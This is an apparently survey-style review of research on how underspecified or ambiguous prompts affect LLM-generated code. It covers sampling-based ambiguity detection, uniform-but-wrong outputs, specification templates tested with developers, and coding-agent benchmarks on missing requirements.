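A model's own tests and reviews often share the assumption that made its code wrong. Another way to look for a wrong guess is to request the same program several times and compare the results. If some versions sort a list in ascending order and others in descending order, the request probably didn't specify which to use.

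### Disagreement as a warning sign

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built a tool around this idea. It works like this:

1. A model writes some test inputs for the request. Software then makes many more by changing them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the request.
3. The software runs every program on the same inputs and groups the programs that give identical outputs.
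4. If there is only one group, the user receives one of its programs.
5. If there are several groups, the model compares a program from each, works out what the request left open and asks the user about it.
6. The model adds the answers to the request and writes the final program.

For the request to "sort a list of elements", the tool's only question was whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an earlier tool that generates questions for the user on every request, produced five. One was about the programming language, although the prompt already contained a line of Python.

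On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 found disagreement in 140 of 427 problems. Ten people answered its questions, and the share of correct programs rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. These people hadn't written the problems, so they worked out the intended behaviour from test cases. The same tests then graded the programs, which may have inflated the gain. But the share also rose from 51.5% to 60.2% on a version of MBPP with about 100 tests per problem, so the answers were useful beyond the few tests the participants saw.

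SpecFix, a tool by Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, rewrites the prompt without asking the user. It generates 20 programs, groups them by behaviour and measures how spread out they are with entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of programs in each group. Entropy is zero when all the programs behave alike and rises as they spread over more groups. SpecFix then picks the largest group that agrees with the input-output examples in the prompt, and rewrites the text to favour that group's behaviour.

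In one case, the model DeepSeek-V3 received the instruction to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". The intended program does both, one after the other, but only 10% of the attempts did. The rest swapped the case of only the consonants. SpecFix added "Additionally" before the second instruction, and every new attempt was correct.

SpecFix raised the share of correct programs by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points across three models and two benchmarks. Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples in the prompts. Reducing disagreement alone improved GPT-4o's score on HumanEval+ by a relative 0.9%, enforcing the examples alone improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%.

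The examples can also expose a mistake that grouping misses. Another prompt asked for a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a network. If the connection A–B appears twice, the program could delete both copies or keep one. The prompt's example showed that both should be deleted, but all 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept one, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the mistake. SpecFix detected that they all failed the example, repaired one of them and added an instruction to the prompt to keep only connections that appear exactly once.

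### When all the programs share a mistake

Many prompts have no example to check against. Richter and Papadakis studied what happens when a model's attempts at such a prompt all behave the same way.

MBPP problem 294 asks for the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, one that mixes data types such as text and numbers. In repeated attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote a program that returns the largest number, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer. For a list containing "apple", 3, 5 and 7.5, the model's program returns 7.5 and the intended one returns 5. The model's reading is reasonable, and few developers would guess that decimals don't count. But because all the programs behave the same way, a tool like ClarifyGPT would put them in a single group and return one without asking a question.

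Richter and Papadakis say that a model has collapsed on an underspecified prompt if its attempts all show one behaviour even though the prompt allows several. The collapse is benign if this behaviour matches P*, the program the user wants, and detrimental if it doesn't. In both cases the user sees programs that all behave the same way and no sign that the prompt left anything open. Telling the two cases apart requires a comparison with P*, which the user hasn't fully described.

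Disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, put this as an inequality. Let E be the chance that a generated program gives a wrong output on a random input, and I the chance that two generated programs give different outputs. When two programs differ, at least one must be wrong, so

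I ≤ 2E

If the user wants one particular output for each input, any disagreement proves that E is above zero. But when I is zero, E can still be anything from 0 to 1.

In tests of 16 models with ten programs per problem, the programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP problems and 66% of the HumanEval problems where the code had errors, so checking for disagreement missed about a third of these problems. Generating 50 programs instead of 10 raised the detection rate for GPT-4o on MBPP from 72% to 81%.

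### What ten matching programs prove

Suppose that each attempt has a probability ε of producing a program that behaves differently from the usual one. The chance that k independent attempts all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of a wrong conclusion that one is willing to accept, gives

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With ten attempts, ε is about 0.26, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. So if all ten programs are identical, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of another behaviour on each attempt is below about 26%. With 25 attempts the limit is about 11%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300 attempts.

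A small sample can easily mislead. DeepSeek-V3 produced the intended reading of the letter-swapping prompt in 10% of attempts, so there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten attempts all missed it.

Richter and Papadakis estimate that ten attempts at each of 378 MBPP problems cost about $13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that 300 attempts at each cost over $391. Even if all 300 programs for a problem were identical, they would show only what the model tends to write. If Claude consistently misses that problem 294 requires returning the largest integer, more attempts will repeat the same mistake.

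### Three models on altered prompts

To measure how often this happens, Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Qwen3-32B. They ran each model on prompts from MBPP, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems, and on versions of those prompts altered to leave something unclear. Their main results use ten attempts per prompt. They grouped programs by running them on the benchmarks' own test inputs, and counted a collapse as detrimental if none of the ten programs passed the tests.

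The altered MBPP prompts came from Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025). *When Prompts Go Wrong* used GPT-4 to write three flawed versions of each prompt. One was ambiguous, one left out a requirement and one contradicted itself. Five researchers reviewed these versions and judged that 85% were realistic and 93% contained the intended flaw. The team edited the others by hand until the reviewers accepted them. The altered HumanEval and LiveCodeBench prompts came from a different dataset.

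Altering the prompts made two programs 2.79 times as likely, on average, to give different outputs on a random test input. But for 50–73% of the altered MBPP prompts, all ten programs behaved alike.

Detrimental collapse, in which the programs are alike but wrong, affected 23–55% of the altered MBPP prompts, depending on the model and the type of flaw, compared with 10–11% of the originals (10–16% elsewhere in the paper). When all ten of GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed on an ambiguous prompt, they were wrong about 46% of the time, so a user could infer very little from their agreement.

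Giving Claude more attempts at the ambiguous MBPP prompts helped only a little. It solved 44.0% of them with one attempt, and at least one of 25 attempts was correct for 52.1%. With the original prompts, it solved about 80% on the first attempt.

The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse on the original MBPP prompts from 15.1% to 10.3%, at no extra cost. Increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 25 lowered the rate from 11.1% to 8.5%.

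These figures may be slightly optimistic for everyday use, where a benchmark's test inputs aren't available. When a model generated the inputs instead, detrimental collapse became 3–14% more common on the altered MBPP and HumanEval prompts, because the new inputs distinguished between programs less well. On LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse fell by about half.

### Questions about the wrong difference

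Richter and Papadakis then used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate ClarifyGPT's conversations. Whenever its programs gave different outputs, the model asked a question, and a second model that knew the intended program answered as the user. This continued until all the programs gave the same outputs.

| Altered prompts | Wrong, no question asked | Correct without questions | Correct after questions | Correct with original prompts |
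|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 23.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.3% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 49.7% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval | 11.0% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

The questions helped on every set of prompts, and on HumanEval they recovered most of the loss. A large gap remained on MBPP, partly because the model generated no questions when its programs gave the same wrong answer.

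Some conversations also went wrong after a question. The model asks about differences between its own programs, and the difference that matters may not be among them. Suppose that all its programs for problem 294 return the largest number but differ in how they handle an empty list. The model would ask about empty lists. After the user answered, the programs would all agree and still return 7.5.

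*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) highlights that, in these simulations, detrimental collapse on the altered MBPP prompts rose to between 37% and 77% after one question. Correct answers also became more common. For the ambiguous prompts, they rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after the first question, while detrimental collapse rose from 23.0% to 37.3%. Both rose because questions make the programs agree, so prompts that had produced a mixture of behaviours moved into one category or the other. By the end, every remaining failure counted as a detrimental collapse, because a conversation stopped only when the programs agreed.

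This still matters to users because disagreement between attempts would have warned them about many of these failures before the questions. Afterwards, they no longer had that warning, and being consulted gave them more reason to trust the result.

### Prompts that lost the intended answer

An underspecified prompt still allows the intended program. Some of the altered prompts don't:

| Original request | Altered request | What went wrong |
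|---|---|---|
| Check whether two numbers differ at one bit position only | Check if two numbers differ | Nothing suggests comparing bits |
| Get the n smallest items from a dataset | Get items from a dataset | Both the number and "smallest" are missing |
| Find the first duplicate element in an array | Find the first duplicate element, "return last one" | The added words conflict with the tests |

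The numbers 5 and 6 are 101 and 110 in binary. They differ at two bit positions, so the original function should return "false". A program that checks whether the numbers differ returns "true", which satisfies the altered request but fails the tests. If all ten attempts do this, the result counts as a detrimental collapse. The reviewers for Larbi and colleagues checked that each prompt was realistic and had the right kind of flaw, but they were not asked whether the original answer still fit a possible reading of the prompt.

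This problem probably inflates the results for contradictory and incomplete prompts the most. The ambiguous version of the bit request, for example, still mentions a "minimal binary alteration", which a careful reader could connect to bits. GPT-4.1-mini's 23.0% on ambiguous prompts is therefore a fairer estimate than its 49.7% on contradictory ones. Even the 23.0% is about twice the model's rate on the original prompts.

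On LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse was common, occurring on 18–32% of the original problems, but altering the prompts left the rate unchanged or slightly lower (0.92 to 1.00 times the original). The alterations reduced first-attempt success by less than three percentage points. Most of these collapses therefore seem to come from the difficulty of the problems. A model can misunderstand a hard algorithm the same way ten times even when the request is complete.

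The altered prompts for LiveCodeBench and HumanEval also contain input-output examples, which can settle what the text leaves open. This may explain why the alterations did less damage on those benchmarks than on MBPP, and is consistent with SpecFix's results.

Ordinary programming errors must also account for some of the collapses on the original MBPP prompts. But the researchers name 12 MBPP problems, including problem 294, whose original wording they found ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Accidental gaps can therefore cause the same failure, though the study doesn't establish how often.

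The three models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Newer models still gave uniform answers in the web-service experiment by Zhu and colleagues, but that experiment didn't treat either choice as wrong, so it can't show how often uniform answers would be harmful.

Detrimental collapse also depends on hidden tests that accept only one reading. The benchmark in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* instead inserts a specific choice into each request and supplies a reference program for each option, so researchers can see which option a model took without counting the other as a mistake.

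### Why Orchid found more disagreement

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often write programs that behave differently when a request is ambiguous, which seems at first to contradict Richter and Papadakis. Its benchmark, Orchid, has 1,304 Python tasks, each with four ambiguous versions. The ambiguity can lie in a word, the grammar, the meaning of a phrase or a missing detail.

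One request is for code that returns the strings in a list that contain a given "pattern". The program could search for the exact characters or treat the pattern as a regular expression, a notation for describing text. In a regular expression, `a*` means any number of a's, including none. Given the strings "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b" and the pattern `a*`, an exact search finds nothing, while a regular expression search returns all four strings, including "b", because zero a's count as a match.

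The researchers generated five programs per request and measured the percentage of program pairs whose test results differed. On tasks based on HumanEval, ambiguity raised this conflict rate from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4 and from 6.8% to 17.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

These results are compatible with frequent collapse, because the conflict rate is an average over pairs. Five programs form ten pairs, and the smallest possible disagreement, one program against the other four, puts four of those pairs in conflict, or 40%. Since every request with any disagreement has a conflict rate of at least 40%, GPT-4's average of 28.3% means that at most 71% of its ambiguous requests produced any disagreement. At least 29% therefore produced no difference in test results, and for DeepSeek-V3 the figure is at least 56%. Orchid doesn't report how many of these matching sets were wrong.

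Like the altered MBPP prompts, some of Orchid's requests make the intended answer hard to find. One asks for "the product of the digits" of a number, while the original task was to multiply only the odd digits. For 3526, the first is 180 and the second is 15. A model that returns 180 every time has read the request in the ordinary way, but according to the tests it has collapsed on the wrong answer.

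Yang and colleagues advise developers to treat differences between programs as a sign that the request needs clarification. That advice is sound, but it doesn't mean that matching programs are safe.

Asking the model directly whether a request is ambiguous worked poorly in the same study. Claude 3.5 flagged 94–100% of the ambiguous requests, depending on the type of ambiguity and the set of tasks, but only about half of the requests it flagged were ambiguous. Each test had equal numbers of ambiguous and clear requests, so a model that flagged everything would have done just as well. The models in Orchid are older than those Richter and Papadakis tested, and newer models may judge requests better.

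The form of the answer may also affect whether disagreement appears. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* mentions work that used the same repeated sampling but had the model express the request in logic instead of code. In that work, differences between readings did appear.

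## Writing the missing rules down: a trial with 72 developers, and evidence that longer prompts can fail

Repeated sampling can reveal gaps in a request after the user has written it. The user could also write a fuller request to begin with. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested how much this helps in a trial with 72 developers, all of whom had recently taken courses on writing software requirements.

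Each developer wrote one of two Python functions with the help of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One function decides whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. The other suggests start times for a meeting, given the day's calendar events and the length of the meeting. Its description says that a valid slot "should respect typical working hours and should not conflict with existing events". That leaves many gaps:

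- when the working day starts and ends
- whether a meeting may start at the moment another event ends
- whether to offer start times every hour, every half hour or at some other interval
- how to order the slots, and which comes first if several are equally good
- what to do with events that overlap or begin before working hours
- what to return if the meeting length is zero

Suppose the working day runs from 9:00 to 17:00, the only event lasts from 10:00 to 11:00, and the meeting takes an hour. Three programs could all satisfy the description and still return different numbers of slots. One that offers start times on the hour returns seven, one that offers them every half hour returns 12, and one that offers them on the hour but doesn't let meetings touch other events returns five.

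### Three groups, two templates

The researchers randomly split the developers into three groups of 24, balanced by Python skill and experience with language models. The first group started prompting straight away. The second group first filled in a light template with headings for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The acceptance criteria were examples of the form "given this, when that happens, then expect this".

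The third group filled in a full template, which kept the headings for goal, inputs, outputs and constraints and added headings for functional requirements, invariants, negative requirements, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. An invariant is a property that must always hold, and a negative requirement is something the program must never do. The researchers supplied only the headings, so the developers had to think of the rules themselves.

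Everyone wrote at least five tests, confirmed that their code passed them and estimated how it would do on the hidden tests. There were 33 hidden tests for each task, sorted into five categories:

| Average result | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Invariant tests failed | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Constraint tests failed | 76% | 71% | 51% |
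| Unsupported-assumption tests failed | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Edge-case tests failed | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Tie-breaking tests failed | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the full template by 47.2%. Failures from unsupported assumptions, the category closest to silent assumptions, fell by 59.5% with the full template. Still, the full-template group failed about a third of the tests, and only one of the 72 programs passed all 33.

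A simple comparison shows a clear difference between the groups. A statistical model that adjusted for the task gave a similar estimate for the full template, 52% fewer failures, but the range of uncertainty was wide (7% to 76%). This result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Which headings mattered

Onagh and Nayebi also examined which parts of a specification were associated with passing more tests. Their odds ratios compare the odds of passing a test (passes divided by failures) with and without each part. Functional requirements had the highest ratio, 2.80, followed by invariants and negative requirements at 2.62 each, tie-breaking rules at 1.99 and exception handling at 1.48. Acceptance criteria had a ratio of 0.37, so specifications that contained them did worse.

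These ratios are probably weak evidence about individual headings, because what developers wrote depended on which template they had. The average program passed 21.62 tests and failed 11.38 in the full-template group, and passed 13.33 and failed 19.67 in the light-template group. The odds of passing a test were therefore 2.80 times as high with the full template, which is exactly the ratio for functional requirements. That ratio seems to reflect only the difference between the two templates.

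The same goes for acceptance criteria, which had a heading only in the light template. The researchers suggest that acceptance criteria appeared more often in harder specifications, but a simpler explanation is that they indicate which developers had the weaker template. The trial supports the full template as a whole but doesn't show which parts a developer could leave out.

The developers left much of what they had specified out of their prompts, which mentioned 60% of the specified elements in the full-template group and 45% in the light-template group. Developers who included more of their specification had fewer failures (14.1 against 19.5), though this difference was not significant after adjustment.

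### A new requirement

The second phase added a rule to each task. Meetings on Fridays could not start after 15:00, and in the resource task at least one resource had to stay free. The Friday rule created another gap in the instructions, because the original description doesn't mention passing a date to the function.

Eight of the 72 programs then failed tests they had passed before: two in the group without a template, two in the light-template group and four in the full-template group. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that full specifications led to more but shallower regressions. Their averages imply that the affected programs lost about one test each with the full template or no template, and about 4.5 each with the light template. The claim of shallower regressions therefore depends on two programs in the light-template group.

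The light-template group also improved a lot in this phase. On a five-point scale based on hidden-test results, it scored 2.55 at first and 3.96 after the change, almost catching up with the full-template group, which went from 3.71 to 4.13. The third group went from 2.13 to 2.33. The paper doesn't explain why the light-template group nearly caught up. Perhaps revising the specification and the code gave these developers a second chance to notice missing rules. If so, a light template and another round of work might achieve much of what the full template did.

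### Confidence in the code

Developers without a template overestimated their hidden-test score by about 23 percentage points in both phases. Passing their own tests gave them reason to be confident, but those tests could leave out the same rules as the code, as with the boundary-condition bugs described earlier.

With the full template, developers underestimated their scores, by 22 points at first and 18 after the change. The researchers describe this as better calibration, but the first error is about as large as the one without a template, only in the opposite direction. Underestimating is probably less harmful, because it leads developers to spend time checking good code, whereas overconfidence may lead them to release bad code. The light-template group was closest at first, overestimating by 6 points, and then underestimated by 17.

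### What the hidden tests reward

The full template has headings for constraints, invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking rules, and four of the five hidden-test categories have the same names. Developers given this template therefore knew what kinds of rules would be tested, though not the rules themselves. The trial is still a reasonable test of a checklist, provided real projects' requirements fall into similar categories.

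A more serious problem is that the researchers based the hidden tests on the task descriptions and on "plausible domain rules", but the developers had no user to ask about those rules. If the researchers assumed a working day from 9:00 to 17:00, a developer who wrote down 8:00 to 18:00 could get a program that followed the specification exactly and still failed. So the trial partly measures how well developers guessed the researchers' rules. A template might help more in ordinary work, where the developer often knows the rules or can find out.

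Filling in a template also makes people plan, and the researchers say their result includes this effect. They checked whether the full-template group had simply prompted more, and adjusting for the number, length and type of prompts made little difference to the result.

The trial used GPT-4o, which was already old when the trial came out in November 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. A newer model might fill in more of the missing rules correctly, which would reduce the benefit of writing them down.

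### Supplying the rules to newer models

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested five models released in 2026 on 50 programming tasks involving money, dates, repeated requests and access control. Each model did every task twice, once from the task description alone and once with the same 267 words of rules placed before it. One rule was to calculate money in exact decimals or whole cents. Another was to check for repeated payment requests, so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice.

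Automated checkers found 148 defects in the 250 programs written without the rules and 23 in the 250 written with them. The reduction was smallest for GPT-5.6-sol, from 12 to 4, because it made the fewest mistakes without the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 to 9. Better defaults seem to reduce the benefit of stating the rules, but they did not eliminate it.

This experiment has the same weakness as the trial, in a stronger form, because the checkers looked for exactly the defects that the rules prohibit. Dhuri also wrote the rules, the tasks and a book that promotes the approach. But Dhuri fixed the analysis in advance and also ran Bandit, a security scanner written by other people. Bandit's count of medium and severe problems fell from 53 to 11. The study didn't test whether the programs worked, and it didn't compare the rules with a neutral text of the same length.

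Many teams already keep standing instructions for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md, but two studies found little benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that these files made agents take more steps and cost more, without significantly changing how many tasks they completed. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents, and attributed most failures to the agents' lack of programming skill rather than missing information about the project.

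Dhuri explains the difference by noting that these files mostly describe how a team works, while a specification describes what must be true of the result. That may be part of the reason, but the studies also measured different things. A program can handle money correctly, as Dhuri's checkers require, and still fail its task.

### Problems solved after a prompt became vaguer

Adding information can also hurt. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, took prompts from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and made them worse in three ways. They then measured the average change in first-attempt success for ten models, in percentage points:

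| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

HumanEval prompts are short, so a deleted requirement may appear nowhere else in the prompt. LiveCodeBench prompts also contain worked examples, input formats and input limits, which often repeat the same information.

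The average changes on LiveCodeBench are small, but many individual results changed in both directions. With vaguer wording, each model solved about 41 problems it had previously failed and failed about 43 it had previously solved. Akli and colleagues highlight 47 cases of consistent improvement, where at least two models went from failing to passing and none went the other way. Vaguer wording accounts for 33 of these cases and a missing constraint for 14.

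Chance could produce a similar number of cases, so this is not strong evidence that some prompts contain harmful detail. The ten models each had dozens of gains and losses across 1,055 problems. If these had fallen on problems at random, about 60 cases would have met the same definition. Each model also gave only one answer per prompt, so some changes may reflect only sensitivity to wording.

In one problem, the program has to find the shortest distance a traveller can cover while visiting every city in a road network. The traveller covers every road twice except those on the final one-way stretch, so the answer is twice the total road length minus the longest path through the network. In the prompt's example, the roads add up to 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. The model instead subtracted the length of the longest single road, 4, and got 14.

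The researchers then deleted the line limiting each road's length to 10⁹, and the model wrote the correct program. They think the limit, together with a warning about large numbers in the example, steered the model towards the wrong formula. In another problem, they replaced "currency" with "resource", and the model correctly processed a chain of exchanges from first to last instead of backwards.

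They also reviewed two models' gains by hand. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they attributed 54% of the gains from vaguer wording to new variable names or more general terms, which they believe stopped the model from recalling an unsuitable solution. For Claude Sonnet 4, they concluded that the constraint, before it was deleted, had led the model to misread the input format in 39% of cases and to choose the wrong algorithm in 35%. These explanations are after-the-fact guesses, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

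Even if the explanations are right, the road example doesn't show that users should leave rules out. The limit on road length doesn't affect which answer is correct, so deleting it didn't make the instructions incomplete. The wrong program also failed the example in the prompt, so a coding agent that ran the example could have found the mistake without any change to the wording.

### Too many rules at once

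Models can fail to follow a rule that affects the result when the prompt contains many others. Yang and colleagues collected 60 requirements for three tasks in *What Prompts Don't Say*, the study of unstated requirements mentioned near the start. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models followed it 98.7% of the time. When a prompt stated 19, GPT-4o followed each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%.

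Some of the requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim, which clashed with other formatting rules. But GPT-4o also largely stopped following an instruction to use analogies and examples, even though that instruction didn't obviously conflict with the others.

The models met 41.1% of unstated requirements in at least 98% of outputs, so a prompt might leave those out to save room for the others. Yang and colleagues tried this with software that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. Accuracy on the full set of requirements rose by 3.8% on average, with prompts a little over half as long.

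However, defaults can change when the model is updated. The researchers compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Accuracy on an unstated requirement had a 5.9% chance of dropping by more than 20% after an update, nearly twice the chance for a stated one. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who relies on a default has to keep checking that it still holds.

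Models were also 22.6% less likely, on average, to meet a requirement if the prompt omitted it. None of the tasks involved writing code, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so a list may become too long at a different point for current coding models. Dhuri's text contains about a dozen rules, some repeated, and the newer models seem to have handled it.

### Which details raise scores

To see how scores change as a coding prompt grows, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, built a set of tests called PartialOrderEval. For each problem, GPT-4.1 looked at the reference solution and wrote a description as detailed as possible. The researchers then made shorter versions by summarizing it or removing parts. They used HumanEval and ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programs in C++. These are the shares of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved:

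| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, parallel programs |
|---|---|---|
| Function header only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Fullest description | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Original benchmark prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, most of the gain came from the first 50 words, which raised the score to 79.9%. The score fell from 92.1% to 86.0% with the fullest description, but the difference is about ten problems, so it is weak evidence that long prompts do harm. Scores on the parallel programs, which split work among several processors, kept improving with more detail.

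As the summaries grew longer, they more often specified the program's main behaviour, its inputs and outputs, its edge cases and the steps of the solution. Zi and colleagues suggest that these details matter most, but they didn't remove them one at a time, so the evidence shows only that the details became more common as scores rose.

The top ParEval scores also warrant some caution. The researchers rewrote some of the fullest descriptions, including 19 of the 60 for parallel programs, until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could solve the problems at least 80% of the time. A description based on the solution can also explain how to write the program as well as what it should do, and a user who could write such a description would already have solved much of the problem.

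Most of these results make sense if a detail matters only when it prevents a mistake the model would otherwise make. Deleting a requirement does more harm in a short HumanEval prompt than in a LiveCodeBench prompt that repeats the same information elsewhere. In Dhuri's experiment, two tasks mentioned time zones prominently, and the models made no recorded mistakes on them with or without the added rules.

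Repeating a rule may even be harmful. Ding (2026), in *Executable but Wrong*, asked models to write short music programs from requests that already stated the tempo, the notes' timing and similar requirements. Repeating these requirements in a structured format lowered first-attempt success from 23.2% to 18.7%. After a failure, the format was useful because software could use it to identify the exact note that broke a rule. Repairs then succeeded 10.8 to 14.8 percentage points more often than with a general error message.

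This account doesn't explain everything. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.3% of HumanEval problems when Akli and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions but kept the function names, and 89.0% when they changed the names too. A function's name usually adds little to a full description, so the model may have used it to recall a familiar solution. Familiar wording can thus help or mislead the model, depending on the problem, and a user can't easily predict which.

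It also doesn't tell users how to find the rules they have missed. The light template had a heading for constraints, where developers could have written almost any rule, but at first it barely helped. Finding missed rules by checking the model's output can be slow. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a requirement applies to one input in five, and the model breaks it in half of those cases. One output in ten then shows the violation, so even a developer who notices every violation would have to check 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

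## Finding the missing requirement or asking for it: agents on real repositories and client jobs

A coding agent can look for a missing rule in the project's files or ask the user for it, and which works depends on where the answer is. If an online shop's code already rounds prices to whole cents, an agent adding a discount can find that rule in the code. But if a client orders a new booking system, no file records which cancellations qualify for a refund, so the agent has to ask or guess.

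### Requirements that the issue leaves out

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, tested agents on 163 tasks from 31 existing Python and Java projects. As in SWE-bench, each task consists of an issue and the tests for the fix that developers merged, and the agent has nobody to ask. The researchers also prepared reference answers for what each issue left unstated:

1. They asked ten experienced engineers from large technology companies what developers need to know before they start, and which omissions most often lead to wrong code.
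2. From the interviews, they derived six categories of missing information and wrote 57 sample questions with answers.
3. AI agents running on GPT-5.4 compared each issue with the repository and the merged fix, then wrote questions and answers about what the issue had left implicit.
4. Another agent checked that the evidence supported each answer, and two of the researchers reviewed them all.

The average issue left about 4.5 requirements unstated:

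| Category | Average per task |
|---|---|
| Functional intent, including how far the change should reach | 1.21 |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 |
| Technical context | 0.72 |
| Business meaning | 0.60 |
| Details of data structures | 0.54 |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 |

One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. When it imports tab-separated files, it removes spaces at the beginning and end of values even if the user has turned this off. An agent has to decide whether the fix should also change the import of comma-separated files. According to the reference answer, it should not.

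The researchers combined three coding tools (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models and ran each combination twice on every task. On average, the agents solved 31.5% of tasks, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each failed run with the reference answers and a reference plan, and assigned the failure to the earliest stage that had gone wrong:

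| Cause of failure | Share of all runs, from lowest to highest combination |
|---|---|
| Missed requirement | 24.5–46.0% |
| Bad plan | 5.5–17.8% |
| Bad code | 7.4–37.4% |

Missed requirements and bad plans together account for 46.7% of all runs, or about two thirds of the failed ones. Assigning each failure to its earliest cause favours this result, because a run that missed a requirement and also contained a coding error counts only as a missed requirement.

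The judge's labels matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases, but the labels may depend on how much an agent writes down. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 40% of tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, yet the judge attributed failure to missed requirements in 26% of the Codex runs and 41% of the Claude Code runs. OpenCode solved slightly more tasks than Claude Code, but its records covered much less of the reference plans.

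The agents were most reliable at identifying the purpose of a change. They did worse on conventions that existing code often reveals. Codex, for example, covered only 42% of the reference points about code structure and naming, and 42% of those about data structures. Better searching would probably help with these, but it can't recover everything. The researchers derived the references partly from the merged fix, which may contain decisions that appear nowhere else, such as the name of a new function.

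### Requests as developers write them

Benchmark issues usually contain more information than the requests developers type into a coding agent. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, analyzed 718 opening requests from real sessions. In 88% of them, the developer described only the bug or the feature they wanted, sometimes with incidental details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were this bare.

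The researchers rewrote 381 of those problems to match the real requests and kept the code and tests unchanged. All seven models tested then solved fewer tasks, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points (6.4 on average). DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The models still solved about 86% as many tasks as before, so in most cases they either found the missing information or didn't need it.

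Success fell more on bug fixes (9.1 points) than on new features (3.7 points). To find out why, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time from the bug reports and tested four of the models. Success fell by only 1.8 points in total when the reports left out incidental details, the description of the user's system and the steps for reproducing the bug. It fell by another 8.0 points when they also left out the desired behaviour.

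This fits the distinction between what an agent can learn from the code and what only the user can tell it. An agent can often reproduce a bug by running the program. But if a developer writes "this crashes on empty input, fix it", the agent may not be able to tell from the code whether the program should return an empty result or reject the input with an error. A request for a new feature already describes the desired behaviour. For these requests, explaining why the user wanted the feature helped by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one of the four models. Casual wording made no consistent difference.

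The tests come from SWE-bench and its successor, and some of them check for exact details, so stating the desired behaviour may help partly because it reveals what a test checks. The study also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at inferring missing details.

### A hundred client jobs

A new program has little existing code to search, so most of the missing information has to come from the client. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from software jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each client had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra went through the recorded conversations between clients and freelancers to work out what each client had wanted, and two reviewers checked the resulting tasks for consistency. The test has five steps:

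1. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and a starter project, with instructions to ask about anything unclear.
2. A simulated client, the model GPT-5.6 Luna with access to the full requirements, answers the agent's questions. A second copy of Luna checks each answer before the agent sees it.
3. The agent decides when it knows enough. After that, it can't ask anything else.
4. The agent writes the software. A job counts as a success only if the software passes every acceptance test.
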